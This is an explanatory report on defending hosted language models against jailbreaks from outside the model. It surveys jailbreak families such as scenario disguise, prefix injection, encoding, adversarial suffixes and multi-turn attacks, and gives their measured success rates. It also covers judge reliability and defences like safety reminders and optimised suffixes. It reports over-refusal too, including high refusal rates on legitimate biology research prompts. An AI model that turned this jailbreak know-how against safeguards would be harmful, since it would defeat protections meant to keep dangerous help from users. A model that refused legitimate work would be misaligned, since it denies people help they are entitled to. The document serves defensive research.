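# Black-box defences for hosted language models: how much refusal robustness can be recovered without hidden states

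## What can a developer see and change when the model is hosted by someone else?

A language model is a program that continues text. It calculates how likely each possible next piece of text is, picks one, adds it to the passage and repeats. The companies behind the strongest models mostly keep them on their own machines and sell access over the internet. A customer's software sends messages to the model and gets replies back. A model available only in this way is a hosted model. The company that runs it is the provider, and the customer who builds an application on it is the developer.

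A homework site does not want its assistant to explain how to make a nerve agent, however the pupil phrases the request. The provider will already have trained the model to refuse, but people keep finding phrasings that get past the training, and the developer can neither retrain the model nor look inside it. The developer can only work from outside the model, by adding safety instructions, rewriting the user's message, adding turns to the conversation, or checking inputs and outputs. These measures are black-box defences, meaning that they use only the messages sent to the protected model and its replies. White-box methods read or change the model's internals, so they are the natural comparison for judging what a developer loses without that access.

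### Refusal training and its gaps

After its initial training on a very large body of text, a model will continue a harmful request about as readily as a harmless one. Providers then train it further on harmful requests paired with refusals, and reward it for refusing. This adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. The model then tends to refuse harmful requests, though not always, and the tendency is strongest when a request resembles those used in the training.

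Providers have also moved away from treating refusal as a yes-or-no decision. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, from August 2025, gives the example of a question about the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display, which could come from a hobbyist or from someone building explosives. The request alone doesn't show which. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-5 on the safety of its answer instead, so that the model gives as much help as it safely can. A modern hosted model may decline part of a request and answer the rest, which makes it harder to decide whether a response counts as a refusal.

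A jailbreak is an input that someone writes to make a model answer a harmful request it would refuse if asked directly. The main families work like this:

- Scenario disguise places the request inside a story, a game or a professional role.
- Emotional disguise wraps it in a plea, for instance from someone in distress.
- Prefix injection tells the model to open its reply with agreeable words, after which a refusal would be an odd continuation.
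- Example-based attacks show the model samples of the wanted behaviour before making the request.
- Stylistic attacks recast the request in an unfamiliar literary form.
- Encoding attacks put it into a cipher or a language that is rare in the training data.
- Adversarial suffixes are strings, often gibberish to a human eye, that an automated search has found to tip the model towards answering.
- Multi-turn attacks spread the request over a conversation, so that no single message looks bad.

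Stylistic attacks are fairly recent. Earlier work tried single forms, such as poems and tales. *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, 2026) rewrote harmful tasks from AILuminate, a standard industry test set, in forms borrowed from the humanities while keeping their intent. If a model fails to refuse these rewrites, it has learned something about how harmful requests usually look but not enough about their intent.

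Models can refuse far less often when a request is disguised. *《全球大语言模型科技安全防范能力测评报告》发布* (沈, 2026) reports on a Chinese assessment that put 313 high-risk questions about science and technology to 38 models, some hosted and some with downloadable weights. Direct requests succeeded 7.6% of the time, compared with 51.3% for scenario disguise, 43.4% for prefix injection and 30.7% for emotional disguise. Adding examples to a disguise did not reliably help the attacker. It raised the success rate of scenario disguise only to 53.8% and lowered that of emotional disguise to 26.5%. Against scenario disguise with examples, 21 of the 38 models refused less than half the time.

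On such a set of models, a defence can hope to recover roughly the difference between 7.6% and 51.3%, though this may be an underestimate. Cisco's *proprietary problems* (2026), a report on 15 proprietary models, points out that widely used safety tests consist of single messages and so understate the risk from an attacker who persists over several messages. Cisco sells AI security products and has an interest in this conclusion, but its description of the tests is easy to check and is accurate for at least the best-known ones.

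### What the provider can see

The provider's software splits text into tokens before the model processes it. A token is often a short word or a piece of a longer one. For each token the model computes a vector, a list of typically thousands of numbers, and revises it layer by layer. These vectors are called hidden states, and $h_t^{(l)}$ denotes the one at token position $t$ after layer $l$. In the usual design, it can depend on all the tokens up to position $t$ but on none after it, so only the vector at the final position can depend on the whole conversation.

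To choose the next token, the model multiplies the last layer's vector at the final position by a fixed matrix $W$. That gives one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, $z = W h$, and the model converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i / T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j / T)}$$

Here $T$ is the temperature, which controls how random the choice of token is. Decoding is the procedure that repeatedly picks a token from these probabilities until the reply is complete.

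A developer receives only the tokens the model outputs. To choose each token, the model computes thousands of numbers per layer, called hidden states. Some of these may carry information that the reply does not show, for example that the request is a disguised version of something harmful. A provider can look for this information with a probe, a small classifier that takes hidden states as input.

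The model processes a conversation as one long sequence of tokens, in which special tokens mark where each turn begins and whose it is. The system turn comes first and contains the developer's instructions. User turns contain what the user typed, and assistant turns contain the model's earlier replies. After the latest user turn, the provider's software adds the tokens that mark the start of the model's turn, called the assistant header, and the model continues from there.

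The system message has no built-in priority over the user's message. Both are tokens in the same sequence, and the model gives more weight to one than to the other only because the provider trained it to. The assistant header is the last thing the model processes before the first word of its reply, when the entire request is available to it. Developers submit labelled messages and the provider's software adds the markers, so developers can choose the wording and order of the turns but normally cannot change the header.

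### One request through an application

When a pupil on the homework site types a question about a chemical reaction, the site's own software receives it before the hosted model does. At this stage the developer can do anything with the text, including passing it on, rephrasing it, blocking it, or sending it to a guard model, a separate model that classifies requests or replies as safe or unsafe.

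If the question goes ahead, the software builds a list of messages: the system message, any earlier conversation the developer wants to keep, the question and perhaps a reminder. It sends the list to the provider, and the developer can't see what happens next until the reply comes back. The provider may filter the input, and it converts the messages into tokens, adds the markers and runs the model. It may also monitor the model as it runs. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the safety research organisation FAR.AI, lists safeguards in use that include input and output filters and monitors that read a model's reasoning before it answers.

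Once the reply arrives, the developer again controls what the user sees. They can show the reply, withhold it, replace it with a stock refusal, or make a second call to have the same model or another one check whether it is acceptable. Each extra call costs money and adds delay, but requires no special permission from the provider.

Developers get some kinds of access only from certain providers, and token probabilities are the most informative of these. In 2025, OpenAI and Google returned the probabilities of the most likely tokens at each step for some of their models, but Anthropic did not. These probabilities are values of $p_i$ from the formula above, so they give a narrow view of the last hidden state. For example, a developer could see that a word that typically opens a refusal was a close second to the most likely first word.

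In 2025, OpenAI offered a free moderation endpoint that took a text from the developer and returned a score for each of several kinds of harm. Google let developers of Gemini applications change the blocking thresholds for categories such as harassment and dangerous content, but not the protections for child safety. Providers also differ on whether they accept a prefill, which is text at the start of the model's turn that the model then continues. Because providers change such features from one model version to the next, a defence that relies on one of them may stop working after an upgrade.

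The definition of "black-box" is partly a matter of convention. *AlcaTRAz* (Reš, Kaška and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a defence that edits the user's message, uses a strict definition in which the defence has no access to weights, gradients, activations or logits. This also excludes token probabilities, which are computed directly from the logits. The strict definition is also the practical one, because a method that needs token probabilities will work on some hosted models but not others.

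| Part of the system | Who controls it | Open to a black-box defence? |
|---|---|---|
| System message; wording and order of turns | Developer | Yes |
| Extra calls; withholding or replacing a reply | Developer | Yes |
| Moderation endpoint | Provider runs it, developer decides whether to call it | Yes, as a guard model that reads only text |
| Thresholds of the provider's filters | Developer, within the provider's limits | No, part of the starting point |
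| Token probabilities | Provider decides whether to return them | No, on the strict definition |
| Decoding | Provider, though developers can often set a temperature or a length limit | No |
| Assistant header, weights, hidden states | Provider | No |

We do not count threshold changes as a developer's defence because they adjust a safeguard that the provider built. One could argue for counting them, since any developer can make them without seeing the model's internals. But it is fairer to set the threshold first and then measure how much the developer's own defences add.

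Outside safety testers sometimes get access that ordinary developers don't. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) distinguishes an interface with the normal user-facing filters from one with the safety filters disabled. An ordinary developer gets the filtered interface, and so can rarely tell how much of a refusal comes from the model and how much from the filters around it.

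### What the attacker knows

A defence that stops current jailbreaks may do nothing against later ones, and how quickly it fails depends on what attackers know about it. Reš and colleagues consider any defence that sits between the user and the model. The user submits a prompt $p$, the defence turns it into $p' = T(p)$, and the model $M$ returns a reply $r = M(p')$. Reš and colleagues distinguish three attackers in this setting.

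The defence-unaware attacker writes jailbreaks for the bare model and does not know that $T$ exists. Researchers simulate this attacker with a static attack set, a fixed list of attack prompts written without knowledge of the defence. The defence-aware attacker knows that some defence is active but not its exact rule, and might avoid whatever defences of that general type tend to catch. The rule-aware attacker knows $T$ itself, and can run it locally, try thousands of variants against it and submit only those that get past it. Reš and colleagues treat this as the worst case and claim no robustness against it. Their experiments used fixed attacks, so they measured robustness only against the defence-unaware attacker. This is common in the literature and is a large part of why its headline numbers need careful interpretation.

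These categories are less stable in practice. A patient defence-aware attacker can learn a good deal about the rule without reading it, by sending many messages to a public application and watching which ones fail. Users also sometimes get a model to repeat its system message, which exposes any safety instructions in it. If the developer has published the method or copied it from a paper, most of it is already public. The wider term "adaptive attacker" covers anyone who changes the attack in response to the defence and its outputs, whether or not they know the exact rule.

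An attacker turned away by the homework site can also go to another application, to the provider's own chat product or to a model with weaker safeguards, and no developer can prevent this. A developer's defence therefore protects the application and its owner, but it has much less effect on how much harmful information is available overall.

### How well hosted models refuse before the developer adds anything

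The value of any of these measures depends on how the model behaves without them. *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes an index for comparing this behaviour across models, launched on December 1, 2026 by Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. The index combines the firm's own versions of four public evaluations (FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench) with a new one, AA-Safety-Adversarial, which tests whether refusals hold under common adversarial techniques. Because a model that refused everything would top any ranking based on refusals alone, the index also counts the share of harmless requests on the same subjects that a model answers. It averages this with the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, giving more weight to refusals.

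Artificial Analysis deliberately limited the scope to harms that nearly everyone condemns, including offensive hacking, self-harm, threats to child safety and weapons capable of mass casualties. It left out areas such as bias and manipulation, where the right response is a matter of judgment, and put off more sophisticated attacks to later versions. A good score is therefore evidence of resistance to well-known jailbreaks, but only weak evidence of resistance to an attacker who adapts.

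Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through the provider's own interface, with whatever filters the provider runs there, but tests models with downloadable weights locally and without safety classifiers. This matches what a motivated attacker would face. A hosted model's lead over an open one may therefore come from its filters, its training or both. A developer can close part of the gap shown in the index by adding a guard model to an open model, but the provider of a hosted model may already run a similar filter.

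Older figures show that an easy set of test requests can hide large differences between models. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists scores for leading models of autumn 2025, on a scale where 1 is best. On SimpleSafetyTests, a set of plainly harmful requests, all of them scored between 0.92 and 1.00. On HarmBench, a harder set, GPT-5 scored 0.98, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.92, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.65 and Grok-4 scored 0.40.

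Newer models have replaced all of these, but providers still differ. In July 2026 FAR.AI estimated what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak four hosted models reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* puts the cost at less than $300 each for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5. The safeguards of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 withstood the same test.

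The most recent numbers come from Gray Swan, a company that runs public competitions in breaking AI models and builds tests from the attacks that work. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. For OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, the chance was 1.4% on chemical weapons and 2.9% on biological weapons. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, released the same month, it was 5.7% and 6.2%.

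Those rates are low for a single attempt, but attackers rarely stop at one. If attempts were independent, fifty at 1.4% would give about an even chance of at least one success, and fifty at 5.7% would give about a 95% chance. Real attempts are not independent, because some attackers are more skilled than others. In the company's competition of late November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, of which 2.8% succeeded, but only 1,179 participants succeeded even once. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for the hardest model to 11.4% for the easiest.

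So a developer using one of the strongest hosted models has little refusal robustness left to recover, at least on the weapons questions that providers guard most heavily. There is much more to recover on a weaker model, and probably on kinds of harm that providers guard less closely.

A refusal may also come from the provider's systems rather than the model itself. The best evidence for this is *RefusalBench*, which tested 19 leading models in May 2026 on prompts from biological research. On identical prompts, refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. The odds of a refusal were about 21 times higher through Anthropic's interface than elsewhere, although the interval runs from roughly 6 to 78 after allowing for the small number of models. Of Anthropic's refusals, 99.8% carried the same safety-policy reason code. *RefusalBench* attributes the difference to the access path, meaning the whole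 route through the provider's systems, and not to the model's weights. Many of the prompts were legitimate research questions, so a high refusal rate is not in itself a good result. However, three models failed to refuse even the fifteen prompts that any model should refuse.

A developer's safety instruction acts on the model, so it can make less difference if much of the refusing happens in the provider's filters. If the developer rewrites the user's message, the provider's input filter receives only the rewritten version. A rewrite that removes suspicious wording could therefore hide an attack that the filter would have caught in the original.

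The hosted model's baseline behaviour can also change over time. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes repeated runs of the same 542 biology prompts on models from ten companies between early October and early November 2026. Most results were flat, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the harmless prompts to about 57% within that month. A developer who had added a defence to that model in October and tested it again in November could easily have mistaken this provider-side change for an effect of the defence.

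## How is a gain in refusal robustness measured?

A developer can measure what a defence adds by sending the same harmful requests to the model with and without it. Both runs should use the same attacks and take place close together in time, in case the provider changes the model in between. The developer should also send harmless requests both ways, to check whether the defence makes the model refuse more of those too.

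### Four rates

The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer. Over $m$ requests,

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} J_i$$

where $J_i$ is 1 if a judge counts the attack on request $i$ as a success and 0 if not. The judge can be a person, a list of phrases or another model. The false refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the defended system refuses.

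Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey and benchmark of jailbreaks and defences, define the defence success rate as

$$\frac{a-d}{a}$$

where $a$ is the attack success rate without the defence and $d$ is the rate with it. A defence that lowers attack success from 40% to 10% scores 75%, but so does one that lowers it from 4% to 1%. The first prevents thirty harmful answers per hundred requests and the second prevents three, so the ratio means little unless $a$ is given as well.

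None of these rates shows what a developer loses by having no access to the model's internals. For that we use the recovered share:

$$\frac{b-n}{w-n}$$

Here $n$ is the refusal rate on harmful requests with no defence, $b$ is the rate with a black-box defence, and $w$ is the rate with a white-box method. A ratio of 0 means the black-box defence did not raise the refusal rate, and a ratio of 1 means it raised the rate as much as the white-box method did. The ratio is specific to this reference and is not a standard measure, so its values have to be calculated from other people's results.

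For example, the benchmark by Xu and colleagues includes PAIR, an attack in which a second model keeps rewriting a request in response to the target's replies. PAIR succeeded 79.5% of the time against the small open model Mistral-7B. A safety reminder in the system message cut that rate by 15%, and Circuit Breakers, a white-box method that retrains the model's weights, cut it by 47%. If we count every failed attack as a refusal, the refusal rate rises from 20.5% to 32.5% with the reminder and to 57.5% with Circuit Breakers, so the recovered share is 12/37, or about a third. On Llama-3-8B, the reminder cut PAIR's success rate by 78% and Circuit Breakers cut it by 76%, so the recovered share is slightly above 1.

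The recovered share therefore depends on the model, the attack and the white-box method chosen for comparison. It is unreliable when $w$ is close to $n$, because small measurement errors change the result a lot. It also doesn't count refusals of harmless requests, so the comparison is fair only if the two defences have similar false refusal rates.

### Repeated attempts

*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) distinguishes the average success rate over all attempts from ASR@N, which counts a request as broken if any of $N$ attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is

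$$1-(1-p)^K$$

With $p$ at 3% and 50 attempts, this is $1 - 0.97^{50}$, or about 78%. A defence that halves $p$ has a defence success rate of 50% on a single attempt, but the benefit shrinks as the attacker persists:

| Attempts per request | Broken without the defence | Broken with the defence | Defence success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 1.5% | 50% |
| 50 | 78.2% | 53.0% | 32% |
| 200 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 5% |

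The calculation assumes that every request is equally easy to break and that the attacker learns nothing from failure. Real requests vary greatly in how easy they are to break. Suppose that half of them break on 6% of attempts and the other half never break. The average is still 3%, but 50 attempts now break only about 48% of requests. An attacker who reads the refusals and revises the prompt can do better than the formula predicts, but the provider may close the attacker's account before the fiftieth attempt.

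Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, allow for differences between requests by assuming that the success probabilities follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. For large $N$ this gives

$$\text{ASR@}N \approx 1 - C N^{-\alpha}$$

where $C$ and $\alpha$ depend on the shape of the distribution. If $\alpha$ is 0.4, ten times as many attempts leave about 40% as many requests unbroken. From 100 attempts per request, their method predicted success after 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, against 12.04 for a simpler baseline. They also found that attacks can change places. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that makes random changes to the text did worse than a rival called ADV-LLM on the first attempt, but had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

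Published comparisons do not always hold the number of attempts fixed. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, describe one in which a method scored 89% with 392 replies per request to choose from, while its rival scored 31% with only one. In their own experiment, they sent 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B, an older open model, 50 times each at a very high temperature. Without any jailbreak, 83% of the requests got at least one reply that counted as a success. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study had reached 88% on that model with about as many attempts, though with a different judge. Some of the 160 requests were not really harmful (one asked for tips on using adult dating apps), so neither figure is a good estimate of danger. Even so, a jailbreak should not get much credit unless it does better than simply repeating the request.

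### Base rates

Most people who use an ordinary application ask for nothing harmful, so even a defence with a low false refusal rate can block more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose that one request in 1,000 is harmful, and that a defence blocks 95% of harmful requests and 2% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 requests, it blocks 95 of the 100 harmful ones and 1,998 of the 99,900 harmless ones, or about 21 harmless requests for each harmful one.

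In general, if a share $\pi$ of requests is harmful, the catch rate is $c$ and the false refusal rate is $f$, the harmless share of blocked requests is

$$\frac{f(1-\pi)}{f(1-\pi)+c\pi}$$

In the example, the false refusal rate would have to fall to about 0.1% before half of the blocks were correct.

The example assumes that the three rates are known and fixed, but a few persistent attackers can send a large share of the harmful messages. If one message in 100 were harmful, the harmless share of blocked messages would fall to about 68%. False refusals also tend to cluster around sensitive subjects, so a chemistry homework site should expect more of them than a test on general questions would suggest. A test of only borderline questions would overstate their rate for most sites. The 95% catch rate is the least certain of the three numbers because it depends on which attacks the tester used.

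### Who decides whether an attack succeeded?

Keyword matching, the judge that takes the least compute, counts an attack as successful if the reply contains none of a list of refusal phrases. Anyone can reproduce the result exactly, but a reply can avoid those phrases without answering the request. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested attacks that translate requests into languages rare in training data. The attacks' success rate was 96.0% under keyword matching and 2.7% under a model judge with a detailed rubric. The researchers read 50 of the replies and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

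A model judge is a language model that receives the request and the reply and decides whether the one answers the other. The rubric in that experiment came from StrongREJECT, a widely used test. The judge decides whether the reply is a refusal ($r = 1$) or not ($r = 0$), and rates how specific and how convincing it is, $s$ and $c$, from 1 to 5. The score is

$$z = (1-r)\,\frac{s+c-2}{8}$$

and Nguyen and colleagues counted anything above 0.5 as a success.

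The measured success rate of an attack also depends on the judge model. Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana (2026), in *Did the LLM Answer the Question?*, used three models to judge whether replies complied, giving each the same yes-or-no question. For one attack, the success rate was 6% with one judge and 88% with another. They ran the attack again for each judge, so the gap may partly reflect different replies. The judges were also small, and larger ones may agree more closely.

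*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judging methods against human labels, using the same underlying model for the five that needed one. The best method, JADES, breaks a request into weighted sub-questions and checks how well the reply answers each. On a set of 400 replies, it agreed with the human labels 92.3% of the time and wrongly counted 5.8% of failed jailbreaks as successes. The JADES team had built that set, but JADES also came first on a second set from another team. On the second set, a judge that gave a single overall verdict was 85.5% accurate, but only 64.7% of the successes it reported were real. Only 73 of the 330 replies in that set were successes, so a judge that called everything a failure would have been 78% accurate.

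The most pessimistic evidence comes from *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which compared four judges with 6,642 human-verified labels and found them on average only slightly better than chance. Another automated judge had already classified all of the labelled replies as harmful. This excluded obvious refusals, so the result overstates how often judges err on replies in general, but it is more relevant to whether a reported attack success is real. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after the researchers corrected for replies wrongly judged harmful.

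Xu and colleagues found much closer agreement with human judgements. The attack success rate measured by Llama Guard, a guard model, differed from the human figure by 8.33 percentage points, and the rate from a panel of model judges was within 0.34 points. But these are overall rates, which can be nearly right even when many individual verdicts are wrong, because false alarms and missed successes cancel out.

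Judge error affects the measured gain from a defence in a predictable way. If the true success rate is $a$, the judge recognises a share $t$ of real successes, and it wrongly reports a share $e$ of failures as successes, then Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected measured rate is

$$t a + e(1-a)$$

In their example, two systems both have a true success rate of 50%, and a judge is 80% accurate on each. Because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two, the measured rates are 60% and 46%. If these were one model before and after a defence that changed only the style of its replies, the developer would calculate a defence success rate of 23%, even though the true success rate had stayed at 50%.

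False alarms also build up over repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe replies, then with 50 independent replies per request it would report about 39% of requests as broken, even if the model never gave a harmful answer. Nguyen and colleagues sampled 100 replies from Llama 2 7B for each of 50 plain requests. Keyword matching counted all 50 requests as broken, while the rubric judge counted half of them.

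Graded scales avoid forcing partial answers into a yes or a no. Reš and colleagues scored replies from 0 for no useful answer to 10 for full compliance. But people find it hard to agree on such fine distinctions. Agreement among their five human raters was 0.511, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Agreement was 0.823 among three raters who sorted the 400 replies in Mu's first set into failed, partial and successful. The two groups rated different replies, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests using fine-grained scores for averages over many replies and not for single cases.

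### When garbled replies look safe

Reš and colleagues used a scale that gives an unrelated reply a 0, the same as a refusal. This is reasonable if the only concern is harm, since such a reply doesn't help an attacker. But a defence could then get a perfect safety score by scrambling every message until the model no longer understood it.

Other judges would score the same defence differently. Davis and colleagues found that, on replies people had labelled incoherent, matching on refusal phrases counted every one as a successful attack, while the plain model judge counted none. The scrambling defence would therefore appear useless under phrase matching and perfect under the model judge. If the developer also used refusal phrases to count false refusals, the rate would be zero, because a garbled answer to a harmless question contains no refusal phrase.

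This can happen with real defences. Circuit Breakers trains a model to produce meaningless text in response to unsafe content, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* warns that such output may make judges less reliable. The recovered shares calculated above for PAIR are also less reliable as a measure of refusal, since some of the failed attacks counted there as refusals may have produced gibberish instead.

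The simplest remedy is to count refusals, harmful answers and other responses separately, and to check whether harmless requests still get good answers. Xu and colleagues measure the change in accuracy on ordinary tasks such as arithmetic. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* describes a common alternative, having a model judge compare the defended model's answers with those of a reference model.

### Static attack sets and the worst case

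An attacker needs only one method that works, so the worst case is the highest success rate that any possible attack could reach. A static attack set contains a few of those attacks, so the highest rate among them is only a lower bound on the worst case.

Attack success rates on the same model can differ greatly. Xu and colleagues ran 13 attacks on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a hosted model from early 2025. GPTFuzzer succeeded 1.0% of the time and ReNeLLM succeeded 79.5% of the time. Someone who had tested only GPTFuzzer would have thought the model almost unbreakable. The average over all 13 attacks was 23.2%, which is also far below what an attacker using ReNeLLM could expect.

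Running more tests of the same kind doesn't solve this. If 300 independent attempts all fail, a tester can be about 95% confident that the success rate for attempts drawn in the same way is below 1%. This bound doesn't apply to other kinds of attack, including those that someone designs after studying the defence. Reš and colleagues note that these tailored attacks have mostly succeeded more than 95% of the time against one well-known defence that randomly edits the user's message.

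## How much does a safety instruction recover?

The simplest black-box defence adds the developer's own text around the user's message without changing the message itself. The added text can be an instruction, a few examples of good replies, or a string that an automated search has found to make refusals more likely. This uses some extra tokens but needs no second model. Most of the detailed comparisons date from 2023 and 2024 and used models that providers have since replaced, so their scores are out of date, but they still show which kinds of text helped most against the same attacks.

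### Reminders, priorities and examples

Xie, Yi and colleagues (2023), in *Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders*, put a short passage before the user's message and another after it, both telling the model to be responsible and avoid harmful or misleading content. They tested this self-reminder by combining ten harmful tasks with 58 jailbreaks from a public website, nearly all of which give the model an unrestricted persona. The attack success rate fell from 67.2% to 19.3% on GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, and from 20.0% to 4.7% on GPT-4. It fell from 14.2% to 5.0% on Llama-2-13B, an open model with a lot of safety training. On Vicuna-13B, an open model without such training, it fell only from 86.7% to 69.6%.

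The test probably overstates the reminder's effect a little, because Xie and colleagues kept only jailbreaks that had worked more than 20% of the time on undefended GPT-3.5, and nobody had selected them for working against a reminder. The reminder's two passages worked better together than either did alone, and the opening one had more effect. The reminder was weakest against a multi-step attack for extracting email addresses, which included a faked reply from the model seeming to accept its new role. That attack's success rate fell only from 93.2% to 80.0%, while the rate for a simpler jailbreak with the same aim fell from 62.6% to 21.0%.

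A reminder mentions safety but doesn't settle what the model should do when safety and helpfulness conflict. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks Through Goal Prioritization*, argued that this conflict is a main reason why jailbreaks work. Their template tells the model to put safety first and gives two worked examples, a harmless question with an answer and a harmful one with a refusal. The model also has to write a short analysis of the request before its reply, which the developer can hide from the user. They tested it on 1,000 prompts, made from 50 jailbreaks and 20 harmful questions, with these attack success rates:

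| Model | No defence | Self-reminder | Goal prioritisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (June 2023) | 66.4% | 28.1% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 48.3% | 7.2% | 3.1% |
| GPT-4 (January 2024) | 11.9% | 2.3% | 0.5% |
| Llama-2-13B | 21.0% | 4.8% | 2.5% |
| Vicuna-7B | 57.8% | 43.7% | 35.0% |
| Vicuna-33B | 68.2% | 56.3% | 19.2% |

Both the examples and the written analysis reduced attack success. On GPT-3.5, it rose from 3.6% to 10.8% without the examples and to 10.5% without the analysis. The exact wording mattered less, since seven versions of the template averaged 4.5% with a standard deviation of 1.8 points. The defence also made small models' answers to ordinary questions worse. On one set of 80 questions, Vicuna-7B's win rate against an older OpenAI model dropped from 72.5% to 50.0%, while GPT-4's dropped from 96.3% to 92.5%.

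The two GPT-4 rows show that such scores quickly go out of date. The self-reminder prevented about 41 harmful answers per hundred attempts on the older version but fewer than ten on the newer one, because OpenAI had made the model itself much harder to jailbreak.

Zhang and colleagues concluded that stronger models are easier to defend because they follow instructions better. Their Vicuna results support this for goal prioritisation, whose defence success rate rose from 39% on the 7B model to 72% on the 33B model. The self-reminder's rate fell from 24% to 17% between the same two models, but was 77% on the much smaller Llama-2-13B. For a short reminder, safety training seems to matter at least as much as size. The benchmark by Xu and colleagues is consistent with this, since a reminder helped Llama-3-8B far more than Mistral-7B.

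A developer can also leave out the instruction and add only examples. In *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023) placed one or two invented exchanges before the user's message, each showing the assistant refusing a harmful request. PAIR's success rate against GPT-4 fell from 20% to 8% with one example and 2% with two. With two examples, it fell from 26% to 2% against Llama-2-7B, but only from 59% to 48% against Vicuna-7B. A self-reminder protected all three models less well, but the comparison is a little unfair because Wei and colleagues put the reminder only in the system message, without the closing passage.

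They also explain why so few examples can be enough. Suppose that a model's replies are a mixture of a harmful distribution $P_H$ and a safe one $P_S$:

$$P = \lambda P_H + (1-\lambda) P_S$$

Each refusal in the conversation is evidence that the text comes from $P_S$. If every example is at least $e^{\Delta}$ times as likely under $P_S$ as under $P_H$, then after $k$ examples the weight on $P_H$ is at most

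$$\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}\, e^{-k\Delta}$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\Delta = 2$, one example reduces the harmful weight to at most 13.5%, and two reduce it to at most 1.8%.

The derivation assumes that the user's request is equally likely under both distributions, so its wording cannot shift weight towards $P_H$. But many jailbreaks presumably work by shifting that weight, so a developer can't use the formula to work out how many examples are enough. Attackers can also supply their own examples. When a message to Vicuna-7B contained ten examples of compliance, two refusal examples lowered the attack's success rate only from 87% to 56%.

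### Searching for better wording

People wrote all of the text so far by hand, guided by guesses about what a model responds to. An alternative is to let a program search for the wording. Zhou, Li and Wang (2024), in *Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks*, did this with the attacker built into the objective. Let $x$ be a harmful request, $s$ the defensive text and $A$ an attack from a set $\mathcal{A}$. Robust Prompt Optimization (RPO) uses two losses:

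$$L_{\text{safe}}(A,s) = -\log p(\text{refusal} \mid A(x), s)$$

$$L_{\text{adv}}(A,s) = -\log p(\text{harmful answer} \mid A(x), s)$$

The first is small when a refusal is likely, and the second when a harmful answer is likely. The search looks for

$$\min_s L_{\text{safe}}(A^*, s), \qquad A^* = \arg\min_{A \in \mathcal{A}} L_{\text{adv}}(A, s)$$

The attacker picks the attack most likely to get a harmful answer past the current text, and the defender then changes the text to make a refusal of that attack as likely as possible. The textbook min-max version, $\min_s \max_A L_{\text{safe}}(A,s)$, chooses the text with the lowest worst-case loss. The two match when the attack most likely to get a harmful answer is also the one that makes a refusal least likely, which will usually be close to true.

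The search itself goes like this:

1. It starts with a suffix of 20 tokens, to go after the user's message, and 25 harmful instructions.
2. Every 50 steps, it selects for each instruction the strongest attack against the current suffix. The candidates are PAIR, a set of handwritten jailbreaks, and GCG, an automated method for finding adversarial suffixes.
3. For each position in the defensive suffix, it uses gradients to shortlist 256 replacement tokens that should make refusals likelier.
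4. It draws 64 candidate suffixes from the shortlists, runs the model on each to get the exact loss, and keeps the best.
5. It repeats this for 500 steps.

A gradient measures how the loss changes when the inputs change slightly. Calculating one requires the model's weights, so a developer can't run the search for a suffix on a hosted model. Zhou and colleagues ran it on Llama-2-7B, then used the resulting suffix on other models, including GPT-4. A developer can therefore use the suffix as a black-box defence, but finding it requires a model whose weights are available.

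Mo, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Fight Back Against Jailbreaking via Prompt Adversarial Tuning*, used a similar search for a 15-token prefix. It alternates between improving an attack string and improving the prefix $d$. For the prefix, it minimises

$$\alpha L_{\text{benign}}(d) + (1-\alpha) L_{\text{refuse}}(d)$$

where the first loss is small when the model gives the reference answer to a harmless question, and the second when it refuses the attacked request. The weight $\alpha$ sets the trade-off between them. RPO has no term for harmless questions, so nothing in its objective penalises a suffix for spoiling ordinary answers. Zhou and colleagues found no unnecessary refusals in their tests, but some replies to short questions mentioned the strange suffix.

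The text these searches produce may not make sense to a person. *Defensive Prompt Patch* (2024) describes a search for readable text instead. A language model rewrites a prototype instruction into a population of candidates, and a gradient-based search then improves them. Xie and colleagues had GPT-4 look at failures on a training set and revise the self-reminder in response. This method needs no gradients, so a developer with only a hosted model could use it. The revised self-reminder beat their handwritten one on GPT-3.5.

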